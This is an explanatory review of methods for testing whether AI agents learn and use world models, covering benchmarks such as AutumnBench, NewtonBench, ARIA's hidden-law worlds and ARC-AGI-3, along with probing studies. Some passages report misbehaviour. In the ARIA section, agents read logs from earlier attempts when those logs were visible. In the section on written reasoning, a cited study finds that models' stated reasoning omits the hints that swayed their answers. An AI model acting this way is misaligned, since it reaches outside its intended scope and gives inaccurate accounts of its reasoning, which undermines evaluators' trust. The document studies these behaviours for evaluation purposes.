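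Action-relative error is also not always the more important part to correct. In a separate experiment with LeWM, the simulator carried out the average of the 30 best-ranked sequences, as the real planner would. Correcting the shared part of the error gave better results on Push-T and Reacher than correcting the action-relative part. The two experiments used different models and different ways of choosing an action, so it's unclear which difference explains the change in results.

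The corrections are only diagnostic, because they use the real outcome of every plan, which an agent does not have when it chooses a plan. They also use different amounts of information, since correcting the shared part of the error takes one average outcome and correcting the rest takes 300 separate ones. The experiment can show which part of the error matters more for a decision, but not which part a developer could reduce more easily.

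Min and colleagues tried to reduce the action-relative error through training, in 72 runs covering six training objectives, four tasks and three random seeds. On Reacher, one objective lowered the error by 8.4%, but the planner's success rate changed by −2.3 percentage points, with an interval from −8.1 to 3.5. None of the new objectives they tested with the full planner clearly improved success over ordinary training. These results don't rule out a benefit of a few points, but nobody has yet shown that the diagnosis leads to a better agent.

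### Choosing a measure

To find out which rule a model has wrong, a tester should start with one-step error on isolated tasks, because earlier mistakes can't affect it. Rollout error is the right measure for deciding how far ahead the agent should plan. A practical limit for planning is the point where the model's rollout error reaches that of a model that always predicts no change.

If the agent will pursue goals that nobody has chosen yet, the tester should check the states and rules directly. Compression and distinction tests suit small deterministic worlds with a complete description. An adversarial search is more practical in larger worlds where a program can check legality, and it is also better when a single impossible prediction could do serious harm. For a program that gives probabilities in a random world, ranking true states against carefully made false ones is more informative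 than counting edits.

For a known task and planner, ranking real candidate plans is the test closest to the decision the agent has to make. The candidates should come from several rounds of the planner's search, because they differ widely at first and hardly at all by the end. This takes a lot of computation, since 300 sequences from each of 256 starting states require 76,800 simulated runs per task. Testers still have to run the agent to confirm that a better ranking improves its performance, and confirming small gains takes many episodes. With 256 episodes for each of three seeds, Min and colleagues' interval for Reacher extended almost 6 points either side of the estimate, so a tester who wants to confirm a gain of 3 points should plan for at least four times as many episodes.

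## Testing whether an agent can discover the rules by acting

An agent that updates its beliefs perfectly will still learn very little about the lever room if it only pulls lever A. When the agent has to gather its own evidence, the test covers inference as well as which experiments the agent chooses, when it stops, and whether it gives up a hypothesis that new results contradict.

If the tester can list every hypothesis, they can score the agent's choice of experiment exactly. After "A: shut" and "B: open", the correct probability for B is 0.783. The value of the next pull is how much its result would reduce the remaining uncertainty on average, measured in bits. (One bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.) Pulling B again is worth 0.27 bits, pulling C or D is worth 0.16, and pulling A again is worth 0.04. As with beliefs,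 comparing each choice with the best one available removes luck from the score. The tester can also judge the decision to stop, because an agent that stops here and names B will be wrong 22% of the time.

Most test worlds have too many possible rules for this calculation, so testers have to judge an agent's exploration by what the agent can do afterwards.

### WorldTest and AutumnBench

Warrier and colleagues set out a general procedure for this, called WorldTest. It has six steps:

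1. The tester tells the agent what type of task is coming, which actions it will allow and how scoring works, but not the particular question.
2. The agent explores an environment that gives no rewards. It can reset the environment to its starting state at any time, and it decides when to move on.
3. The tester draws the details of the question at random and changes the environment so as to pose it.
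4. The agent works out how to act in the changed environment from what it has learned.
5. The agent acts there for a fixed number of steps.
6. The tester computes a score from the agent's actions and observations alone.

In the lever room, the tester might secretly change which lever is in control during the test and ask the agent when the change happened. The score depends only on behaviour, so the same test works for people, programs and language models.

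AutumnBench applies this procedure to 43 small grid worlds, 17 of which involve chance. Each world has three tasks, for 129 problems in total. In masked-frame prediction, the agent watches a recording with part of the grid hidden and picks the missing part from six options. In change detection, a rule changes during the test and the agent must report the first step where the change shows. It gets partial credit for a late answer and none for an early one. In planning, the agent must bring part of the grid into a target arrangement without using resets.

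Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five models from 2025, and later added Claude Opus 4.6, from 2026. The human participants scored 90.2% overall.

| Model | Change detection | Masked frame | Planning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 19.8% | 44.2% | 55.8% | 39.9% |
| o3 | 22.2% | 27.9% | 32.6% | 27.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 9.5% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.3% | 25.6% | 14.0% | 19.9% |
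| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.6% | 25.6% | 20.9% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 7.7% | 19.5% | 20.9% | 15.7% |

Some of these scores are no better than chance. Guessing gets 16.7% on masked frames, with a standard error of almost 6 points over 43 problems, so the two Gemini models' 25.6% could be luck. On planning, an agent that acted at random for up to 1,000 steps reached the goal 39.9% of the time, more often than any of the five original models. It may have taken many more steps than they did, but its success shows that an agent can reach some of these goals more by persistence than by understanding.

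A low score also doesn't prove that an agent failed to discover the rules. Warrier and colleagues gave one baseline agent the true program of every world, and it still did much worse than people on all three tasks. As in a substitution test, supplying the true rules showed that part of the difficulty lies in using them.

### Resets and failures to revise

People reset at least once in all 43 worlds, while Claude 4 Sonnet never reset in 31 of them. The other four models each went without a reset in three to eight worlds. People also tended to repeat similar actions after a reset, more than the models did. On a scale where 1 means the actions before and after were the same, people averaged 0.637 and the models between 0.188 and 0.360. Replaying a sequence with one change is a good way to isolate a rule, so people may have been using resets to run controlled experiments.

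Warrier and colleagues don't claim that models would score higher if they reset more, and their figures give some reason to doubt it. Of the five original models, o3 had the highest score and the least similar actions around its resets, and Claude 4 Sonnet came second although it rarely reset. Good players might also reset more because they already have an idea worth testing. A tester could check whether resetting improves scores by removing the reset button for a random half of the human participants and seeing whether that half scores lower.

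A more useful diagnostic is the share of a world's rules that came into effect at least once while the agent was exploring. People averaged 92.5% and the models between 69.3% and 82.5%. An agent has no chance to observe a rule that never comes into effect. If the rule did come into effect and the agent still got the question wrong, the agent failed to infer the rule or to use it correctly.

Warrier and colleagues also report that models often kept relying on the rules they had learned even after noticing that the test contradicted them. This finding comes from reading the models' notes, so it is weaker evidence than the counts of resets. The notes also show that poor revision is hard to separate from poor experiments. In one world, Claude 4 Sonnet pressed the arrow keys, saw a blue cell move, and concluded that the left key moved it right and the other keys moved it left. It then checked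 whether the cell moved by itself, but used an action called "step" that wasn't on its list of actions. Nothing happened, so it concluded that nothing in the world moved by itself. In the test, the cell moved while nobody pressed anything. Giving every agent the same wrong hypothesis and the same contradicting observations would let a tester measure revision separately.

### How far to trust the comparison with people

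The human score of 90.2% is based on the 80th percentile of the 20 people who attempted each problem, not on a typical person. Warrier and colleagues chose this percentile because participants varied in how hard they tried. On a problem marked right or wrong, the human baseline is 100% even if only five of the 20 people succeed. Each model had one attempt, so a model with the same 25% chance of success would score zero three times out of four. A fairer comparison would use the median person, or give the model 20 attempts and take the 80th percentile of its scores.

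Single attempts also make the ranking of models uncertain. With 129 problems and a score near 30%, the standard error can be as large as 4 points, so the gap of 1.9 points between o3 and Claude 4 Sonnet is too small to show which model is better.

The wording of the prompt may matter more than that. On a subset of 24 problems, Claude 4 Sonnet averaged 0.26 with the original prompt and 0.06 with a version that an automatic prompt-improving tool wrote. Its rank among three models fell from first to last. The difference is only about two standard errors, but it makes any ranking based on one prompt doubtful. No prompt brought a model near the human score, and the gap is too large for these weaknesses to explain.

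### Separating poor experiments from poor inference

Unlike AutumnBench, finite automata such as the row of four rooms in the previous section have a reference agent that explores perfectly. *Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?* (Menaged, Lior and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on a hidden automaton that accepts some strings of the letters a and b and rejects the rest. The agent can ask whether the automaton accepts a particular string (a membership query) or propose a complete automaton (an equivalence query). The environment either confirms the proposal or returns a counterexample, a string that the proposed and true automata treat differently.

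Two classical algorithms, L\* and TTT, always find the automaton within a known number of queries. Menaged and colleagues let each model make up to twice as many queries as the better of the two needed, so every problem was solvable within its budget. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of six models, identified 85% of automata with four or five states. No model identified more than 25% of those with eight or nine states. There were only 20 automata in each size range, so 25% is five successes, and the true rate could be between about 9% and 49%. That is still clearly below the classical algorithms, which solved every problem.

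To find the cause of each failure, Menaged and colleagues gave the agent's evidence to three standard programs that infer an automaton from a fixed set of examples. If any program found the right answer, the agent had collected enough evidence but failed to use it, and the researchers called this a reasoning failure. If none did, they called it a planning failure, meaning the agent had made poor queries. Most of the weaker models' failures were planning failures, and the share was smaller for the stronger models.

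The same kind of analysis showed that Alchemy's trained agent made poor use of good evidence, but the three programs here are not ideal observers. They can miss an automaton that the evidence determines, so some failures attributed to planning may be reasoning failures. They can also arrive at the right automaton when the evidence fits several. For automata this small, a tester could use a search program to check whether any other automaton of the same size fits the evidence.

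After about 60 steps, even the most consistent model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, wasted around 20% of its queries on strings it had already asked about, automata it had already proposed, or automata that its own evidence ruled out. The true share is probably higher, because this count leaves out new strings whose answers the agent could have worked out.

Equivalence queries also make the task easier than real exploration. An ordinary environment doesn't confirm that an agent's whole theory is right, or give a counterexample when it is wrong. For one simple automaton, which accepted every string containing at least one b, Gemini 3.1 Pro needed only three equivalence queries and no membership queries. The confirmation also means the agent doesn't have to decide when to stop, as it does in WorldTest. Menaged and colleagues return a random short counterexample, because always returning the shortest one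 would reveal that the agent's automaton matches the true one on every shorter string.

### Noise and code in NewtonBench

*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on altered laws of physics, so a remembered formula would be wrong. The agent chooses the inputs of an experiment, such as a mass or a velocity, receives the output, and finally submits an equation for the law. Each of the 108 altered laws appears alone, in a simple system, and in a complex system where the agent has to separate the law's effect from those of other equations it already knows. GPT-5 found 92.4% of the easy laws when they appeared alone, but only 29.9% of the hard laws in complex systems.

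Adding random noise at a level of just 0.0001 reduced GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 13–15%. As the noise increased to 0.1, the model found the right form of the equation less and less often, while its equations' prediction error stayed fairly stable. A wrong equation can evidently fit the data almost as well as the right one. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) used NewtonBench with newer models but without noise, so it didn't test whether those models have overcome this weakness.

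Zheng and colleagues also gave the models a code interpreter. It helped the weakest models and made the stronger ones worse:

| Model | Accuracy without code | Accuracy with code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.9% | 69.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.0% | 62.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 51.5% | 44.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.3% | 37.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.3% | 16.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 4.6% | 13.0% |

These are averages of four runs. The loss for Gemini 2.5 Flash is far larger than the variation between runs, while the losses for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are small. Zheng and colleagues suggest that weak models use code for help with arithmetic, while stronger ones use it to fit an equation they already have and so stop looking for a better one. In support, they found that Gemini 2.5 Flash used fewer phrases such as "what if" and "alternatively" once it could run code, though they describe this evidence as correlational.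 A tester could check the explanation by allowing code only after the agent has written down several different equations.

### ARIA's hidden-law worlds

*Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), published in June by the British research funding agency ARIA, describes a test set in five virtual worlds unlike anything on Earth. The worlds cover chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal inference, and each has about five hidden rules. The agent, Albert, is a language model in several roles. In one it proposes hypotheses and experiments, in another it chooses which to test and when to finish, and in a third it operates the instruments. Albert can work for up to 24 hours before it submits a theory. Language models then count how many of the true rules the theory contains.

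GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. Gemini 3.5 Flash found every causal relationship in the causal world, and GPT-5.5 missed one. In the other three worlds, neither model found more than three of the five rules.

These results look better than an average run because ARIA ran each model three times in each world and kept only the best run. Suppose an agent has an even chance of finding each of five rules. It finds 2.5 on average, but the best of three runs averages 3.4, which raises its score from 0.50 to 0.68. A second agent that finds three rules every time would score 0.60 and rank below it, although a user with time for only one run should prefer the second agent. ARIA also doesn't penalise false rules, so an agent can add guesses to its theory without lowering its score.

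A more serious fault in early runs was that agents sometimes tried to read about previous attempts instead of running new experiments when old logs or shared folders were visible. ARIA notes that this is sensible behaviour, since old logs are useful evidence, but the runs are then no longer independent. This loss of independence is especially harmful with best-of-three scoring, because a third attempt could build on the first two. ARIA now runs each attempt in its own sandbox and restricts what the agent can remember.

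### The harness is part of what is tested

The memory an agent is allowed within a single run matters just as much. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games whose players must work out both the rules and the goal without instructions. Its score compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number people needed. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* explained why its model GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from its past moves and brief notes. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarises the history when it grows too long, instead of deleting old messages. The score on the public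 games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but the organisation behind the benchmark soon found an even larger effect.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026, reports a newer model's scores on two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between actions and compacts long histories.

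| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores on the two harnesses, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different reasoning settings, but the gap is still 36 points at maximum effort. Reasoning effort made a large difference on the Standard harness and almost none on the other. This is probably because an agent that has lost its earlier reasoning has to think hard to reconstruct it. The comparison is a substitution test for memory, and it shows that most of Astra's failures on the Standard harness were not failures to understand the games. Preserved reasoning and compaction changed together, so the comparison can't show which helped more.

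Scores from different harnesses are easy to mix up. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement. ARC Prize now publishes both results because the Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the other shows what a model can do with the memory its developer designed for it.

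Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels when run at maximum effort on the Provider Adapter harness. That baseline is the median number of actions among players who completed the level, so it excludes everyone who gave up. The result is strong evidence that a current model can discover rules efficiently by acting, at least in games with deterministic rules and fixed goals, a limit that ARC Prize acknowledges.

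In AutumnBench, models kept their written notes but not their private reasoning. Menaged and colleagues also discarded the reasoning, and they told the models to output only queries, so the models couldn't leave themselves notes. The harness may therefore have caused some of the repeated queries and forgotten evidence in these earlier results. Running the same automata with reasoning preserved would show how much it contributed.

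### Choosing a design

The exploration budget should be large enough for a good agent to succeed, and a simple calculation gives a minimum. The lever room starts with 2 bits of uncertainty, and an agent that is 95% sure of one lever has at most 0.37 bits left. A pull gives at most 0.40 bits of information on average, so even a perfect agent needs more than four pulls on average to become 95% sure. With only three pulls, success would depend mostly on luck. If there is no limit, as in WorldTest, an agent can make up for poor experiments by running more of them, so the tester should record how many actions each agent took.

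To test whether an agent knows when to stop experimenting, the tester can lower its score for each experiment. A second ARIA test does this while the agent mixes 40 compounds to make the best material it can. ARIA ran this test 50 times for each model and configuration, and found that letting agents write code or remember strategies from earlier runs helped surprisingly little.

The agent's answer can be a stated rule, a set of predictions or a way of acting. A stated rule most directly shows what the agent has discovered, but a person or model has to judge whether it matches the truth. The language model that judges equations in NewtonBench agreed with human experts 98.3% of the time, so it might get five or six of the 324 tasks wrong, and a difference of a point or two between models could come from the judge's errors. A tester can score predictions without a judge, as *Model Discovery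 Agent* (2026) does with an agent's forecasts of experiments it has not run. But the noise results in NewtonBench showed that an agent can predict well with the wrong rule, so a tester should ask for both a rule and predictions where possible.

The number of runs needed depends on the smallest difference between models that matters. With 129 problems and success rates near 30%, the tester may need three runs of each problem per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 10 percentage points, and 28 runs for a gap of 3. If an agent will get several attempts in real use, the best of several runs is a fair measure, but the average should be reported too.

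An evaluation should penalise false rules, or at least count them. If a world has five rules, one agent might submit four rules, all true, while another submits 20 that include all five true ones. Counting only true rules favours the second agent, by 5 to 4. The F1 score, which combines the share of true rules found with the share of submitted rules that are true, gives the first agent 0.89 and the second 0.40. Another good way to check for false rules is to test agents in a world with nothing to discover. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) includes a room with ordinary physics, three balls and a grey tile that does nothing, so any strange new law an agent reports there is made up.

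Every run should start in a fresh sandbox, with no access to earlier logs, shared folders or stored memories. The tester can check this isolation by leaving a log with an invented rule somewhere the agent shouldn't be able to reach. If that rule turns up in the agent's theory, the isolation has failed.

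## Telling model-based reasoning from memory and habit

An agent that pulls B in the lever room may have predicted what each lever would do and picked the best. It may instead store a number for each lever, called a cached action value, that rises after a success and falls after a failure, and pull the lever with the highest number. Choosing this way is a habit. The agent may also have memorised a policy, a fixed mapping from situations to actions, or its training data may have contained a description of the room. All four agents can open the door equally often, so an end-to-end test can't tell them apart.

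An agent that plans with a model can apply one new fact to every decision it affects, while a habit changes only as the agent repeats the action and experiences the result. Testers therefore often change one thing after the agent has learned the task, then look at its first choices afterwards.

### Changing what an outcome is worth

Psychologists developed the best-known test of this kind, devaluation, for rats. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for food. Then, away from the lever, they gave the rats the same food followed by an injection that made them ill. When the rats returned to the lever, they pressed it less, although pressing had never made them ill. Adams reported a year later that rats with much more training kept pressing, as expected of a habit.

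Suppose a robot at a junction can turn left or right. Each way leads through three rooms to an exit, worth 4 points on the left and 2 on the right, so the robot learns to turn left. The tester then lowers the left exit's reward to 1 point, places the robot directly at that exit a few times, and returns it to the junction. A planner turns right immediately. A robot that relies on cached values turns left, because it has not made that turn since the change and its stored value for it is still 4.

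The first choice matters because a robot acting on habit will also learn to choose correctly after enough trips. If each trip moves the stored value a tenth of the way towards the points received, the value of turning left drops below 2 after 11 trips. Over 50 trips, this robot would choose correctly 78% of the time without any planning. Researchers testing animals avoid this problem by giving no reward during the test, so the animal has nothing new to learn from.

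An agent can also pass without planning. If it receives its goal as an input, it may have memorised a separate policy for each goal, so the tester should use a change that never occurred in training. Another agent may store where each action eventually leads, called a successor representation, and multiply this by each place's current value. It would turn right immediately, without predicting the steps in between. A rat that feels ill may also press the lever less because it does less of everything. A second lever that delivers a different, unspoiled food controls for that.

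### Changing the environment in one place

A tester can detect a successor representation by changing the route. Suppose the tester swaps the last doors, so that the left-hand rooms now lead to the right exit and the right-hand rooms to the left exit. The robot experiences this change only from the last room on each side. A robot that plans combines the new final step with the earlier steps it already knows, and changes its turn at the junction. A robot that uses a successor representation still has a record that a left turn ends at the left exit, and needs to make the whole trip again to correct it.

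*The LoCA Regret* (Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) turned this idea into a standard test called local change adaptation (LoCA). The agent first learns the whole task. The tester then changes one region and confines the agent to that region, so the agent can't practise the decisions that lead there. The tester then starts the agent elsewhere and measures how quickly its behaviour adapts. The original experiments changed a reward, but the same design works for changes in dynamics.

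The changed region should be several steps from the decision. If the change were in the next room, an agent that caches a value for each room and looks only one step ahead would pass.

Failure is also ambiguous, because an agent that uses a world model can still fail. Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) found in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* that PlaNet and DreamerV2 adapted poorly, although both use learned world models to choose or learn their actions. An agent may keep training its model on old recordings that contradict the change, or may forget the junction while it learns about the changed region. The tester can check for both problems by examining the model's predictions at the junction and in the changed region. If the predictions are right and the agent still turns the wrong way, the problem is in how it uses the model.

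### The two-step task

The two-step task tests for planning in an environment where rewards keep changing. In the version from *Model-Based Influences on Humans' Choices and Striatal Prediction Errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011), the player first chooses between two options. There are two possible second stages, and each option leads to a different one with probability 0.7 and to the other with probability 0.3. The player then chooses again and may win a reward, whose probability drifts over time.

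Trials with a rare transition help distinguish planning from habit. Suppose "left" usually leads to a red room, but this time it leads to a blue room and the player wins there. A player acting from habit becomes more likely to choose "left" again because it preceded the win, while a player who plans should switch to "right", which leads to the blue room more reliably.

| Last trial | Habit favours | Planning favours |
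|---|---|---|
| Usual room, reward | Repeating the choice | Repeating the choice |
| Rare room, reward | Repeating the choice | Switching |
| Usual room, no reward | Switching | Switching |
| Rare room, no reward | Switching | Repeating the choice |

Daw and colleagues found a mixture of both patterns in people. But Akam, Costa and Dayan showed in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (2015) that a more elaborate habit can produce the whole right-hand column. An agent could learn four rules by trial and error: after a reward in blue, go right; after no reward in blue, go left; and the reverse for red. It would then look like a perfect planner without storing anything about where the choices lead. The risk of mistaking habit for planning is greatest with agents that practise the task for a very long time, as trained networks usually do.

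To catch this, a tester can swap the usual destinations once, late in the test, and show the agent the new transitions without any rewards. A planner then reverses its choices, while the four rules produce the same choices as before. The swap must be new to the agent, because an agent that saw many swaps in training could have learned a habit for handling them.

The tester also needs enough rare transitions. About 60 occur in 200 trials, and if half of them bring a reward, the difference between the two rates of repeating has a standard error of up to 13 percentage points. Detecting a difference of 20 points will therefore take many more trials.

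### Ruling out recall

None of these changes helps much if a language model was trained on text about the task, because it may recognise the changed version too. One remedy is to vary how much recognisable information the model receives. *PHYSGYM* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) presents 97 physics problems at several levels, each hiding more information than the last but keeping the physics the same. The model has up to 100 experiments to find the equation, and in each one it chooses the inputs and observes the output.

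| Information given | Gemini 2.5 Flash | o4-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full description of the problem | 66.0% | 62.9% | 22.7% |
| Names and meanings of the variables | 49.5% | 41.2% | 20.6% |
| Names only | 36.1% | 32.0% | 21.6% |
| Neutral labels such as "var_1" | 30.9% | 27.8% | 12.4% |

All three models solved about half as many problems in the bottom row as in the top row. With ten or more variables, Gemini and o4-mini solved problems only when they had the full description. The drop does not measure recall, because a model with the full description can also derive the equation by reasoning from known physics, and hiding the description prevents that too. The bottom row better indicates what the models can discover from experiments alone, although they still have the clue that the equation comes from physics.

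Chen and colleagues also found problems that a model solved when given less information but failed when given more. They interpret this as inconsistent use of prior knowledge. A misleading first guess could produce the pattern, but so could ordinary variation between runs, and repeating each problem several times would help show which. Ordinary variation could also explain Claude's fall from 21.6% to 12.4%, which they interpret as sensitivity to variable names. The difference is nine problems, or about 1.7 standard errors if the two sets of results are independent.

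Inventing the physics is a more direct way to prevent recall. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) has 22 simulated worlds with features such as hidden particles, extra dimensions and forces that vary over time. The agent places particles, receives slightly noisy records of their motion, then submits an explanation and a program that predicts the motion. To pass, it needs a normalised prediction error below 10% and a score of at least 0.9 out of 1 for its explanation, which a language model grades using a rubric that experts wrote.

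Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26.4% of worlds on a single attempt and GPT-5.5 passed 21.7%. With five attempts at each world, they passed 50.0% and 36.4%. GPT-5.5 predicted more accurately than Claude Opus 4.7, but its explanations scored no higher. Its explanations stopped improving after about four rounds of experiments, while its prediction error kept falling. Wiemann and colleagues suggest that it settled on one kind of law early and then adjusted the numbers in it.

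They also ran a version in which the simulator set the particles' starting positions at random. Both leading models did better when they chose their own experiments, while this made little difference for open-source models. Recall of the final law can't explain the gain, since the law was the same in both versions.

Agents can still use recall in invented worlds. One of the public worlds has a force that fades exponentially with distance, which physics textbooks call a Yukawa force. An agent could recognise the form and then fit the force's strength. To test whether memory overrides evidence, a tester could describe a world in familiar terms, such as planets around a star, but give it an altered law. An agent that submits the textbook law despite contrary data is relying on recall.

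### Behaviour, probes and edits

An agent that passes all of these tests behaves as if it had a world model. Researchers disagree about whether this behavior is enough to show that it has one, and language models trained on board games have become the main test case.

One position is that testing behaviour alone is enough. A world model matters because of what it allows an agent to do, and no one could memorise the right response to every possible change. On this view, if an agent keeps acting correctly after changes it could not have anticipated, a user has nothing further to worry about. WorldTest uses this standard, which a tester can apply even to a network whose workings are secret.

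A tester sees only a sample of behaviour. In Balogh and Jelasity's experiments, the best chess models looked almost perfect in ordinary games, yet an attack forced illegal moves from every model. The attack was itself a behavioural test, and seems a better one than ordinary games, so a defender of the behavioural position can accept this result. But passing any particular set of tests is then only provisional evidence, and structural measures such as compression and distinction have the same limit.

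Others argue that the tester has to find the representation inside the network, because an agent with an accurate model may still act badly if its planner is bad. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *General agents contain world models* that a method based only on actions may miss the agent's knowledge, while a probe (a classifier trained on the network's internal activity) could find it.

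The best-known example is Othello, a game in which players place discs and flip their opponent's. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a network only on lists of moves, yet their probes could recover the state of the board from its activity. A probe with enough capacity might work out the board by itself. To check for this, the tester should train the same probe on an untrained network and see whether it does equally well.

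Even a clean probe result shows only that the information is present. A stricter standard requires the tester to alter the representation and see the behaviour change to match. Li, Hopkins and colleagues also did this. They changed the network's activity so that the probe read a different disc on one square, and the network's predicted moves shifted towards those legal on the altered board. The intervention worked even for positions that no real game could reach, which the network could not have memorised. This is strong evidence that the network used its board representation to choose moves.

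The chess results suggest the opposite. Balogh and Jelasity's attack on the recovered board made the model trained on ten million random games play an illegal move 54% of the time, less often than random legal moves did. Training a network to report the board alongside its moves did not make it harder to attack. Their strongest attack succeeded against 97.2% of starting positions without this training and 97.6% with it.

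They also calculated which small changes in the network's last layer would most affect the probe's error, and which would most affect the error in the predicted move. The directions of these two changes were almost at right angles in all 24 models. They conclude that the recovered board has no causal role in most of the models.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. In a space of 768 dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular. More importantly, the last layer comes after most of the computation. A network could use the board in its middle layers to work out which moves are legal, then carry the board and the legal moves forward separately. Editing the earlier layers, as the Othello researchers did, would settle whether the two kinds of network really differ, but Balogh and Jelasity did not do this.

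Richens and colleagues warn that using edits to prove that an agent has a world model risks circular reasoning, because the test assumes competent behaviour under altered conditions, which already implies a causal model. This is not a serious problem for the Othello result, because the researchers measured the altered behaviour rather than assuming it. The assumption matters more when an edit fails, since the agent may have a good model but respond badly to a state of activity that never arises in normal use. Edits of the same size in random directions are a useful control because they show how much disruption comes from simply disturbing the network.

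The Othello edits also do not show how the network computes the board. A later analysis, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), argues that the network combines many partial rules and has no unified model of the game. Representing the current board is also not enough for a world model in the sense of something that predicts the results of actions. To test for one, an evaluator would have to edit the network's representation of a move's consequences and check whether its choice of move changes.

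How much evidence a tester needs therefore depends on the claim. Observing an agent's behaviour under many changes is enough to predict how it will perform under similar ones. A probe can support the claim that a network contains some information, but only an edit can show that the network uses it.

### Why written reasoning is weak evidence

A language model often writes out its reasoning before it acts. The text may say that B controls the door, so pulling B should work. This may not be a record of model-based planning, because the text can leave out what determined the answer.

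*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) showed that a model's written reasoning can omit what influenced its answer. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and selected the cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer, evidently because of the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. An agent could similarly recall a solution and then write a plausible derivation.

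Evaluators can also make the opposite error and underestimate an agent's reasoning. Ríos-García and colleagues (2026), whose findings Wiemann and colleagues cite, studied the written reasoning of scientific agents in eight fields. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of cases and revised a belief after a refutation in only 26%, even when they reached correct answers. These figures cover only the written reasoning, and a model might use evidence without writing about it. That possibility fits the earlier finding that models' internal beliefs can follow Bayes' rule more closely than their stated beliefs.

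The text may still help the model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness that kept its reasoning, which suggests that the text contributes to its performance. A tester can check this by changing one step, from "B controls the door" to "D controls the door", and letting the model continue. If it still pulls B, either that sentence was not guiding the action or the model noticed the false statement and corrected it, so the tester should read what it writes next.

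### What competence at long goals implies

Richens and colleagues give the behavioural position its best support. They prove that an agent competent at enough multi-step goals must contain a model of its environment, and that a tester can recover the model just by giving the agent goals and observing its choices.

The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, that its transition probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state and doesn't choose at random. Its goals are sequences of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. The length of the longest sequence is $n$. For every goal up to that length, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance, so $\delta$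 is 0 for a perfect agent. The theorem assumes nothing about how the agent works or learned.

*General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), another version of the paper, outlines the recovery procedure. The tester sets a goal that the agent can achieve in one of two incompatible ways, and the agent's first action shows which it has chosen. Suppose the agent knows that B controls the door, so that nothing is hidden, and the tester wants to know how often B opens it. The goal is either to pull A first and then have the door open at most $k$ times in ten pulls of B, or to pull D first and then have it open more than $k$ times.

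The true probability is 0.8. If $k$ is 7, "more than seven" has a 68% chance and "at most seven" has 32%, so a perfect agent starts with D. If $k$ is 8, the chances are 38% and 62%, so it starts with A. The tester raises $k$ one step at a time and finds that the agent switches at 8 out of 10, which gives an estimate of 0.8 without the agent having to state a probability.

An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late. If $P$ is the true probability of a transition and $\hat{P}$ the tester's estimate, the theorem guarantees that

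$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a probability of 0.8, this gives the following maximum errors:

| Longest goal, $n$ | $\delta = 0.1$ | $\delta = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| 101 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

An agent with a tenth of the best possible chance of success can therefore contain a good model, as long as it maintains that level on very long goals. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If a transition has a probability of 0.001, the maximum error at $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$ is 0.005, nearly five times the probability itself, so a generally competent agent can still know almost nothing about a rare accident.

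Real agents are unlikely to meet the condition on every goal. Richens and colleagues tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and every agent failed completely on some goals, so the guarantee was of no use for these agents. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. These results are encouraging, but they come from a very small environment.

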